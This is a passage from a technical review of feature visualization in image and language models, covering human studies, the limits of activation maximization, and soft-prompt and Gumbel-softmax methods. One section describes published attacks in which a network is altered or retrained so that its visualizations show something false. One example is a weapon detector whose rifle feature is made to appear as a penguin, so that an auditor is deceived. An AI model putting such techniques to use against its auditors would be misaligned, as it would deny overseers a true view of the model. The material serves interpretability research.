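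That makes comparisons between networks doubtful. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported, since Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only strongly activating reference images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants either clicked where they thought an SAE latent was active in a new photograph or described the latent in their own words. They were shown a picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the latent, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. On a scale where clicking a spot of average activation scores 50, the median click score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labeled images.

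Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the latents represented. Confidence is therefore weak evidence of understanding, at least when comparing models. Every participant saw all three kinds of evidence, so the study doesn't show how much the MACO picture contributed.

### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

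A network can also show one thing in its visualizations and respond to another in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a few neurons to GoogLeNet. Suppose someone wants a feather detector to look like a donut detector. Let $F$ be the activation of the feather neuron and $D$ that of the donut neuron. A small added classifier gives $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for images produced by optimization. The new neuron $A$ then combines them, with $k$ a large constant:

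$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

Suppose the donut neuron's activation is $D = 3$, the feather neuron's is $F = 8$, and $k = 100$. For a photograph, the first term is ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and the second is 8, so $A$ matches the feather neuron. For an optimized image, the first term is 3 and the second is 0, so $A$ matches the donut neuron. Gradient ascent on $A$ therefore produces an image of a donut, even though $A$ still detects feathers in photographs.

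Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit into a network that changes its feature visualizations while barely affecting how it processes ordinary images. The circuit relies on a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during optimization. These are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs, and the classifier was right 99.49 percent of the time. When the researchers used the circuit to shuffle the visualizations among the neurons of a whole layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a variant of the circuit, they made the visualizations of neurons show the Mona Lisa.

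Another of their methods needs no classifier. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so they added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. Optimization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

An auditor could find these additions by inspecting the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the architecture alone and retrained the weights. Let $q$ stand for the numbers the optimizer adjusts, such as pixels or wave coefficients, and $q_t$ for the image the attacker wants to show. Around the usual starting points, and along the path from there to $q_t$, they trained the feature to have the activation

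$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert q_t - q \rVert^2$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient of this function is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which always points straight at the target. With a step size of $\epsilon$, each step reduces the distance to the target by a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$. If that fraction is 0.1, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations on real photographs close to their original values.

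The proof covers plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked, though less precisely, against the 2017 method with random transformations. When the target was a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, a ResNet-50's image for "wolf spider" took on the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the ball's green color, but not the photograph's layout. The attack lowered the network's accuracy from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. Among networks trained on small images, those with more parameters were generally easier to manipulate.

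The most worrying example is a weapon detector that Bareeva and colleagues trained with assault rifles deliberately labeled as harmless. Before the attack, an auditor could have visualized the rifle feature, recognized a rifle, and found that the feature counted as evidence against a weapon. After the attack, the visualization showed a penguin. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3 to 98.0 percent.

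An auditor can detect this attack because the retraining preserves the feature's behavior on photographs. The rifle feature's top 100 photographs included no penguins, so an auditor who compared them with the picture would notice the conflict. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate top photographs too, so neither kind of evidence is reliable when the network's developer is dishonest.

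### Unaltered networks

Sabotage is probably rare, and it isn't evidence that pictures from ordinary networks are wrong, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. If an optimized picture of a cat shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

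Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing can have unusual textures and still show a cat. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss because those layers respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their result is about the 2017 method, and VITAL should do better on this test, almost by design, because it matches the activations of real images in earlier layers.

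### What a maximum says about a function

Their theoretical result is more general. Suppose a person knows the inputs on which a feature reaches its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, along with those two values. How well can that person predict the activation on some other input? A guess halfway between the two values is never off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can guarantee anything better. For any prediction rule $\hat{f}$ and any feature, there is another feature with the same highest and lowest points for which

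$$\max_x \left| f(x) - \hat{f}(x) \right| \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds even for someone who knows that the function is a trained neural network, or that it always increases with its inputs.

For example, suppose two neurons each take two pixels as input, with values between 0 and 1. The first computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the second $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so they have identical visualizations. But when only the first pixel is white, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Limiting the total size of the input, as in the 2009 method, would distinguish them, but only for someone who already knew that the neurons were linear.

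The theorem limits what can be guaranteed in the worst case. Real features may be much more predictable, and the 82 percent accuracy in the first human experiment suggests that people can often generalize correctly from a maximum. The problem also applies to a feature's top photographs, which are likewise only examples of very high activation. But the theorem does show that a better optimizer alone cannot make the images reliable, because even a perfect maximum leaves most of the function unknown.

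### Better pictures and natural examples

Most of the human experiments used the 2017 method, and the pictures have improved since. In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues asked people to describe images of classes without telling them the class, then scored each description by its similarity to the true class name. The worst 5 percent of descriptions began at a similarity of about 0.5 for VITAL images, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. Participants also rated VITAL higher than MACO for how well its pictures of inner neurons matched the neurons' top image patches.

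The last result follows partly from VITAL's method, which optimizes for resemblance to those patches. The main comparison was with other synthetic images, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that photographs help people more.

Showing several different synthetic images is good practice, but it doesn't make them as helpful as photographs either. Borowski and colleagues already used nine diverse images per channel. Going from one reference image to nine improved accuracy for both kinds of image, but more for photographs.

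The best response is to use optimized images alongside natural ones, as *Feature Visualization* did from the start and as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. In the occlusion experiment, the mixed condition gave no higher accuracy than photographs alone, so the combination may add little on average. It is useful in particular cases where one kind of image corrects the impression given by the other. Photographs showed that the penguin was fake, and an optimized image drew attention to the diagonal composition shared by a Stable Diffusion latent's top images.

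Geirhos and colleagues advise using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it. By that standard, the method works for images because it often gives people a readable hypothesis, such as "this channel detects dog fur". That hypothesis still needs testing. If it is right, fur without a dog should activate the channel, and covering the fur in a photograph should lower the activation more than covering the eyes. The hypothesis should also hold for photographs that activate the channel moderately, which come from a dataset rather than from optimization.

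## Why the same procedure breaks down on tokens

Gradient ascent on a language model often fails before anyone has a hypothesis to test. Thompson and colleagues give the standard reason, that the input is discrete. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, and there are no valid inputs between one token and another. This explanation is correct, but it groups several separate problems together. Some affect the optimizer and others affect the person reading the result, so fixing one may not fix the others.

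### No small steps, and nothing to read in between

In *What does BERT dream of?* (2020), Bäuerle and Wexler tried to adapt feature visualization to BERT, a transformer language model from Google. Gradient ascent depends on small steps. In their example, a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, but no series of small steps leads from the word "green" to the word "red".

An optimizer can change embeddings by any amount because they consist of ordinary numbers, but a model with 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 valid embeddings, scattered through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A screen can display the pixel halfway between green and red as a dull yellow, but the vector halfway between the embeddings of "green" and "red" doesn't correspond to any word, so there is nothing to show a reader. The model still computes an activation for that vector, but the activation may not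 mean much because the model never received such vectors as input during training.

A researcher can convert the optimized vector back to text by taking the token with the nearest embedding. This always returns a token, even if the nearest one is far away, and that token may activate the feature much less than the vector did.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject the idea that the embeddings lie on a smooth, regular surface. Such a surface would help because ascent could follow it from one token towards another. The tests do not establish what structure the embeddings have instead.

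### A toy model with three tokens

Suppose that a prompt is one token long, that each embedding is a single number $e$, and that the feature's activation is

$$f(e) = 2e - e^2$$

The current token is at 0, and the vocabulary has two others, at 0.5 and 3. The three tokens have activations of 0, 0.75 and −3, so the token at 0.5 is the best choice.

The slope of this function is $2 - 2e$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488, and approaches $e = 1$, where the slope is zero and the activation is 1. The nearest token to 1 is at 0.5, and switching to it lowers the activation to 0.75.

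With pixels, this loss would be negligible. Moving a distance $d$ away from the peak lowers the activation by $d^2$, and rounding moves a pixel by at most 0.002, so the loss would be at most 0.000004.

The alternative is to stay on real tokens and use the gradient to choose among them. The slope at 0 is 2, so the estimated change for each token is twice its distance from 0:

| Token at | Estimated change | True change |
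|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

The estimate ranks the tokens in the wrong order, and the token it ranks first lowers the activation. The error is the square of the distance, which is 0.25 for the near token and 9 for the far one.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models fail to process properly, identifies the same cause in real models. The gradient gives a Taylor approximation, which is most accurate close to the starting point, and a replacement token may be far from it. Cardoso and colleagues have since measured how noisy these gradient estimates are for SAE latents. *GlitchMiner* therefore considers only nearby tokens, which in the toy model would leave the right one. But the best token may not be nearby, or may have little in common with its neighbors. For example, Bäuerle and Wexler found a BERT neuron that responded strongly to "for"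 but much less to the tokens with the most similar embeddings.

### How many prompts there are

Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts of 12 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts is

$$50{,}000^{12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{56}$$

There are too many possible token sequences to try them all. *Language Model Features*, an online article about neurons in GPT-2 and Llama, describes running every one-token input through the smallest GPT-2 model in about two seconds. At that rate, all the two-token inputs would take 28 hours, and all the three-token inputs about 160 years.

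A search can instead change one token at a time. From any prompt, there are 12 × 50,000 = 600,000 single swaps. That is still too many to test at every step on a large model. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues tested 76,800 candidates in an entire run. The search therefore needs a shortlist, and if it uses the gradient to make one, the same estimation error returns.

The number of possible inputs can't be the main reason that text is hard, though. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{362{,}500}$ images. Gradient ascent works on images because a single gradient gives a usable direction for every value, and each step changes all of them slightly. For a prompt, the gradient estimates the effects of 600,000 token swaps, but each swap may be too large a change for its estimate to be accurate.

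In the one-token experiment, there were only 50,257 candidates, yet for all four neurons shown, gradient descent on the embedding led to a different token from the exhaustive search. The number of possible prompts therefore cannot have caused these failures, though four neurons in one small model are not enough to tell how often they happen.

Some features also give the optimizer very little signal to follow. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a narrow, rarely active latent may respond to just one token in the vocabulary. An image feature for fur can respond weakly to a slightly furry texture, and ascent can then strengthen that response. The single-token latent may not respond at all until the search happens to try its token.

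### What can replace smoothness

The simple regularizers for images rely on neighboring pixels being similar, but neighboring words in a sentence need not have similar embeddings. A total variation penalty on text would be lowest for a prompt such as "dog dog dog dog", which has no variation.

*Language Model Representations and Features*, from the same website as the GPT-2 experiment, argues that there is no reason to expect language to have the properties that blurring and random shifts rely on. Blurring assumes that the input is smooth, and shifting assumes that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. Smoothness clearly doesn't carry over to language, but the claim about shifts is debatable, since a sentence usually means the same a few words further into a text.

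Without some other constraint, the search will almost certainly end in gibberish, because nearly all prompts are gibberish. A 12-token prompt stays below Thompson and colleagues' cross-entropy limit of 6 only if the language model assigns it a probability of more than $e^{-6 \times 12} = e^{-72}$. The probabilities of all 12-token prompts add up to 1, so fewer than $e^{72}$ of them (about $1.9 \times 10^{31}$) can stay below the limit, which is less than one prompt in $10^{25}$.

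No simple formula picks out those prompts, so researchers use a language model's probabilities as the constraint. This learned prior has the same drawback as an image generator. If the resulting prompt is a sensible sentence about courts, it may be hard to tell which parts the feature requires and which parts are there to make the text fluent.

### Odd pictures and odd sentences

People can understand more of a distorted picture than of a distorted sentence. Görgün and colleagues write that their optimized images sometimes resemble paintings by Manet but are still understandable. Even pieces of bell pepper scattered across an image are recognizable as bell pepper. A sentence depends much more on the order of its parts. This comparison between pictures and sentences is a judgment from examples, since none of these experiments measured how much distortion people tolerate in each medium.

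For a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, one of Thompson and colleagues' prompts was "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82. The prompt with the highest activation, 6.71, was "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent", with a perplexity of about 157,000. Its activation is more than twice as high, but the text suggests little beyond a vague connection to legal notices.

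Gibberish is less of a problem when a feature responds to a short phrase. The "example" neuron reached an activation of 10.13 on the prompt "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example", where the last words still stand out. If a feature depends on the meaning of a whole sentence, the prompt may contain no such phrase.

### Is the transformer to blame?

Today's language models differ from the early image classifiers in architecture as well as input. Most are transformers, while CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are convolutional networks. Vision transformers are a useful comparison because they process continuous input with much the same layers as a language model. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch's pixel values by learned weights to get a vector, which takes the place of a token embedding. Unlike a token, a pixel can be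 changed slightly, which changes the vector slightly, and at every stage there is a patch that a person can look at.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, applied activation maximization to 38 vision transformers of various designs. They maximized the sum of one feature's activation over all the patches, using 400 steps of gradient ascent with a total variation penalty. Each step used eight altered copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 32 pixels, random color changes, and noise that faded out by the last step.

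The resulting pictures were readable and progressed from edges and textures in early layers to objects in later ones, as in convolutional networks. For example, one feature's picture looked like gravel. The validation photograph that activated this feature most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

The method produced readable features in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and temporarily expand its vector from 768 entries to 3,072. For keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention layers use to move information between patches, it produced mostly high-frequency noise. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network packs too many concepts into the 768 entries of these vectors. They didn't test this directly, but their results show that even with continuous input, getting a readable picture can depend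 on which feature is optimized. Some of the failures on text may have the same cause, which better handling of tokens would not fix.

Later evidence on transformers is also mixed. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with partly covered photographs, testing 174 people on output units from three networks. People did significantly worse on the vision transformer than on ResNet50 or VGG16. This difference was across all groups, including one that saw no optimized pictures, so the pictures may not have caused it. Pictures made with the 2017 method gave no significant advantage over having none, but people did better with MACO's pictures than with the older ones.

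Görgün and colleagues tested two large vision transformers, one with 16-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches. CLIP identified the class of only 4 percent of MACO's images for the first and 18 percent for the second. The convolutional ResNet50 fell between them. With VITAL, which uses reference photographs, the transformers reached 68 and 56 percent, respectively. Smoothness and a natural spectrum are therefore often too weak a prior for images as well, in both transformers and convolutional networks.

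Even when the input is continuous, researchers don't always use optimization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applies the same objectives to a vision transformer and three convolutional networks. But in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a large study of features in three vision transformers, people interpreted the features by looking at the images and patches that activated them most.

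Transformer layers do not by themselves prevent activation maximization. This makes the discrete input a more likely cause of the trouble with text, but the comparison can't prove it because vision transformers and language models also differ in other ways. The vision transformers in these studies mostly learned to classify images or match them with captions, while language models learn to predict the next token. Pythia-12B has about 140 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16, the model in most of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples. Each patch in a standard vision transformer can also attend to every other patch, whereas a token in a model like GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

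*Language Model Representations and Features* comes closest to changing the input alone. It describes an experiment that put the patch-reading stage of a vision transformer in front of GPT-2's trained layers, then optimized an image from noise. Patterns of color formed starting from the top left, and much of the image hardly changed. One-way attention helps explain this. With three positions, changing the first input can affect the activations at all three, while changing the last can affect only those at its own position.

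But GPT-2 had learned from text, so there was no reason to expect a recognizable object. The experiment can't show whether a language feature becomes readable once its input is continuous. A researcher could test this better with a model that accepts both images and text, by optimizing an image and a prompt for the same feature.

There is also evidence that gradient ascent can sometimes work despite discrete input. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used a continuous mixture of tokens and got higher activations than a simple corpus search on a model smaller than BERT. A similar method was unreliable on BERT itself. Discrete input creates the difficulty, but its severity also seems to depend on the model.

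### Three ways for a search to fail

When optimization fails on a language model, the search may have found no text that strongly activates the feature, or it may have found text that does but is unreadable or unlike the text that normally activates it. Each of these failures needs a different check.

Low activation is the easiest problem to detect, because the search should at least match the activation of the best corpus example. Thompson and colleagues ran their search on the "example" neuron 60 times from different random starts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Phrases about examples dominate only above an activation of 5, so someone who had done only the worst run could have missed what the neuron responds to most strongly.

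Unreadable text can produce a very high activation, so a high activation doesn't show that a prompt is readable. A fluency score helps but doesn't measure readability exactly, so people still have to look at the prompts. For example, the prompt that begins with "Longlowball" has a cross-entropy of 7.68, well above the limit for plausible text, but a reader can still find the relevant phrase in it.

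Text can also be fluent, easy to understand and strongly activating, yet give the wrong impression of what a feature usually does. A search for the maximum leaves out the many unrelated prompts that activate the "example" neuron more weakly. It may also combine triggers that writers rarely put together. One of the neuron's prompts, which ends with "(ie example, if", has a cross-entropy of only 3.81. Images have the same problem, so tokens aren't the cause. A similar remedy is to look at ordinary text that activates the feature moderately.

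Cardoso and colleagues used a rating scale that helps to separate these failures. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, saw an explanation of each latent, its top corpus examples and the optimized prompts. They rated each prompt from 1 to 5:

1. There is no visible pattern.
2. The prompt is in the right general area, but the pattern isn't clear.
3. The pattern makes sense, but not from the prompt alone.
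4. The pattern is present but differs from the examples, for instance because it is in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and matches the examples.

The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a prompt activates the latent more than every corpus example but is rated 1, the problem is readability. If a prompt rated 1 also has low activation, the search probably never found the pattern. A 4 is ambiguous, since the prompt may show a real use of the feature that the corpus examples lack, or an unusual input that happens to activate it. Even a prompt rated 5 may be unrepresentative, because the raters compared it with the corpus examples that activate the latent most, and those may be unrepresentative too.

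## Optimizing continuous vectors in place of words

The simplest way to apply gradient ascent to text is to let the optimizer adjust the input vectors freely, then look for matching words afterwards. Other versions tie the vectors more closely to real tokens during the search.

### Rounding free vectors to the nearest word

Researchers call a sequence of freely optimized input vectors a soft prompt. For a prompt with $T$ positions, the optimizer looks for

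$$E^* = \arg\max_{E} f(E), \qquad E = (e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

and then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Poerner and colleagues tried this on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Imaginet has two recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and share a table of word embeddings. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts the visual features of the scene in the caption. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word. Rounding them to words produced five-word phrases that did worse than the best phrases from the captions.

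*Language Model Features* objects that a low cosine proves little, because cosines tend to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. It reports an optimized vector in Llama 7B that was much closer to "calling" than the embedding of "called" is. The warning is fair, but another result in the article gives reason to distrust the method. Optimizing embeddings for neuron 2,000 in Llama's first block produced the word "called" five times in a row, and an untrained copy of the network produced the same result. Neurons 0, 1 and 2 produced the tokens numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the vocabulary. These words can't describe anything the model learned, and they probably come from the way the article turns vectors back into tokens.

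### Mixing tokens

An optimizer can stay closer to the vocabulary by adjusting the proportions of a mixture of tokens. At each position, the model then receives

$$e = \sum_v p_v\, m_v$$

where $m_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $p_v$ is its weight. A one-hot vector is the special case with all the weight on one token. Without limits, the weights can become very large or negative, so Poerner and colleagues optimized a score for each token and passed the scores through a softmax. The weights are then positive and add up to 1.

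This still doesn't force the optimizer to choose a word. In the toy model from the previous section, the three tokens lie at 0, 0.5 and 3, and the activation peaks at 1. A mixture with two thirds of its weight on the token at 0 and one third on the token at 3 lands exactly on the peak:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$$

The token at 0 has the most weight, but its activation is 0. The best token, at 0.5, has no weight. On Imaginet, softmax mixtures and free vectors both did worse than corpus search.

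### Lowering the temperature

The Gumbel-softmax trick pushes the mixture towards single tokens as the search goes on. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight, divides by a temperature $\tau$, and applies the softmax again:

$$\tilde{p}_v = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big((\ln p_w + g_w)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

where each $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

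The temperature controls how evenly the formula spreads the weight. Without noise, two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 the weights become 0.51 and 0.49, and at 0.1 they become 0.98 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches a one-hot vector (*A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN*, 2025). Annealing means starting with a high temperature and lowering it slowly, so that the optimizer can try many mixtures early on but has to settle on one token per position by the end.

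The noise changes which token ranks first. In the example, the token with a weight of 0.4 ranks first 40 percent of the time, exactly as if the program had sampled a token according to the weights. A blend that works only in precise proportions therefore does badly on average.

Even so, the model processes blends of tokens for much of the search. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) calls the resulting inaccuracy a mixing error and avoids it with a "straight-through" version. This version feeds the model only the top token, so every activation comes from a real token, but it still uses the mixture to compute the gradient.

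Poerner and colleagues compared the methods on 160 random neurons from Imaginet's projection layers, which produce the model's outputs. Only the annealed Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search, by a clear margin for both networks. The table shows the best phrases for one neuron in the visual network and for the neuron that scores "race" as the next word in the language network.

| Neuron | Method | Best five words | Activation |
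|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, 315th | Corpus search | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 |
| Visual, 315th | Gumbel-softmax | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| "Race" | Corpus search | finish line at a horse | 9.45 |
| "Race" | Gumbel-softmax | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

The optimized phrases aren't grammatical, but their subjects are obvious. The misspellings come from Imaginet's own vocabulary. For the visual network, the phrases rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that those words in the top captions contributed little to the activation. The "race" phrase also referred to motorcycles, while the top caption mentioned only horses. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, since a list of the top ten captions might have included motorcycles too.

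### Why annealing failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler used the same method on BERT. They began each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most, yet the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but it was still unreliable.

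The single-word failures are useful because the right answer is known. For one neuron, Bäuerle and Wexler tried every token in the vocabulary at one position in the sentence, and "hands" gave the highest activation. During annealing, "hands" had a very low weight, and the search dropped it as the temperature fell and could not bring it back. That left the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. As in the toy model, the tokens that made a good mixture were bad choices on their own. The neuron that responded to "for" may be hard for another reason. Similar tokens activated it much less, so nothing nearby leads the search towards "for".

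The method worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reconstruct a sentence from its activations. They ran the sentence through BERT and saved all of one layer's activations. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and minimized the difference between its activations and the saved ones. This recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. From some layers, "duties" came back as "interests", "include" as "reflect" and "sites" as "venues", which keep roughly the same meaning.

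So annealing can find words in BERT, at least under favorable conditions. Reconstructing a layer constrains the input more than maximizing a single neuron does, because few inputs reproduce all 768 activations for each token, while many mixtures can make one activation large. Reconstruction also has a guaranteed answer, because the saved activations came from a real sentence. When maximizing a neuron, there may be no text that gets near the activation a mixture reaches.

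### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how large that gap can be. They dropped the softmax and the annealing and let the weights take any values. For each of 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers, they optimized the input at one position, between the start-of-text and end-of-text markers. They then tried every vocabulary token in that position to find the best real one.

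The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best tokens produced 1.28, about 3 percent as much. Vector length doesn't explain the difference, because the optimized vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the embeddings of the best tokens.

The vectors did not resemble words either. Their average cosine to the closest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 to the nearest of 30,522 randomly oriented embeddings, so chance alone could produce a value like 0.124. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most, so rounding the vector to its closest word would nearly always have given the wrong answer.

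The results improved when Baeumel and colleagues optimized for many neurons together. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons whose activation on that word came closest to their maximum across all words. They then optimized a vector to maximize the group's average activation and checked whether the original word was the one closest to that vector.

| Neurons in the group | Original word was closest |
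|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 250 | 67% |
| 450 | 65% |

With 450 neurons, the optimized vector's activation was only 1.7 times the word's. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they used each word to choose its group and so knew in advance that a real word would activate those neurons strongly. It does show that gradient ascent can find a word when optimizing enough neurons that respond strongly to it, much like reconstructing a whole layer.

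### Do words miss what a neuron encodes?

Baeumel and colleagues read the gap between 42.5 and 1.28 as evidence that words capture very little of what a single neuron encodes. If so, Gumbel-softmax gives a misleading result even when it works, because it restricts the optimizer to words, which can't express what the neuron encodes. They also allow that the optimized vectors may instead be adversarial examples from a part of the space where the activation has no useful interpretation.

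The rival explanation fits the evidence better. BERT trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, and when Baeumel and colleagues plotted the optimized vectors, the vectors lay in a separate region from the words. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a similar finding that other soft prompts were out of distribution compared with token embeddings. Plain gradient ascent on an image network also produces static with a huge activation, but that isn't a good reason to think that photographs of fur miss 97 percent of what a fur detector does.

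The figure of 1.28 is also low because it is the highest activation from any single word on its own, and a neuron that responds to a phrase may barely respond to any one word. A fairer comparison would use the sentences from a corpus that activate the neuron most.

A neuron's response to a vector that no text can produce is of little use for predicting how the neuron behaves on text. Baeumel and colleagues themselves propose regularizers that pull the vectors towards real embeddings, and their first trials made the vectors more like words. Single neurons may still not stand for words. Many are polysemantic, and Baeumel and colleagues may well be right that a one-word description is usually inadequate.

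### When rounding works and when it doesn't

Engineers usually train soft prompts to improve a language model's performance on a task without changing its weights. Researchers have often tried to read the trained vectors as words. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the tokens nearest to a trained vector usually had related meanings. When prompts were trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, words such as "science" and "technology" were often among the nearest tokens. But the longer prompts made little sense as text.

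In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the rounded text as gibberish that loses all of the soft prompt's benefit. They also tested a compromise called PEZ, which rounds the vectors at every step, computes the gradient at the rounded tokens, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. On yes-or-no questions, T5-small, a small language model, reached 62 percent accuracy with soft prompts and 38 percent with PEZ, the same as with no prompt.

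The tokens nearest to an optimized vector are poor evidence of what it does, even when they form readable text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) showed that a soft prompt can solve one task while its nearest tokens spell out the definition of a different or even contradictory task. Such prompts performed within 2 percent of the best soft prompt of the same size.

Recent work has optimized soft prompts to produce particular activations inside a model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) starts with a steering vector that makes a model answer in German when added to its activations. Akar then optimized 20 soft tokens at the end of an English prompt so that the activations in four layers matched those the steering vector would produce. With these soft tokens, Gemma 2 2B answered 29 of 30 prompts in German, but it answered none in German after each soft token was rounded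 to the nearest real token.

A search over real tokens with the same target got German answers to 16 of the 30. Doubling the strength of the steering vector narrowed the gap, with 26 for the token search and 28 for the soft tokens. On another model, Qwen3-1.7B, the token search won 29 to 21 because the soft tokens often led to empty answers. Akar thinks the stronger vector pushed the activations to extremes that the model couldn't turn into text. Optimizing without being limited to the vocabulary usually worked better, but it didn't help find words.

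Rounding doesn't always fail. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft tokens for a model that accepts images and text, and replacing each one with the nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. It isn't clear why this case is different. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) considered rounding too unreliable for language models. To find prompts that shift a model's activations along chosen directions, some built from SAE latents, they used EPO, a search over real tokens.

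### Asking the model to describe the vectors

Rounding treats each vector separately, while a language model can process all of them together and describe them in words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested this on a problem with a known answer. They told a model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it write thousands of number sequences, which carried no visible trace of the animal. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors that made the same model likely to produce those numbers. Finally, they put the soft prompt in place of the model's instructions and asked the model to repeat its instructions.

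The model sometimes gave a stock reply, such as a line about being a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues therefore built the description one sentence at a time. At each step, they sampled 64 continuations, measured how well each partial description predicted the numbers, and kept the best four. The final text named the animal in 18 of 20 cases.

A Gumbel-softmax method never named the animal. Its gibberish still predicted the numbers nearly as well as the readable descriptions did, with a loss of 0.452 compared with 0.437. The loss with no prompt was 0.523. The optimizer had solved the stated problem well, but a reader could learn nothing about the animal from its output.

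Other attempts to put soft prompts into words have had partial success. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, extracted descriptions from the model's internal representations of the soft prompt. The descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompt got better at its task. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. The translations kept 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance on average.

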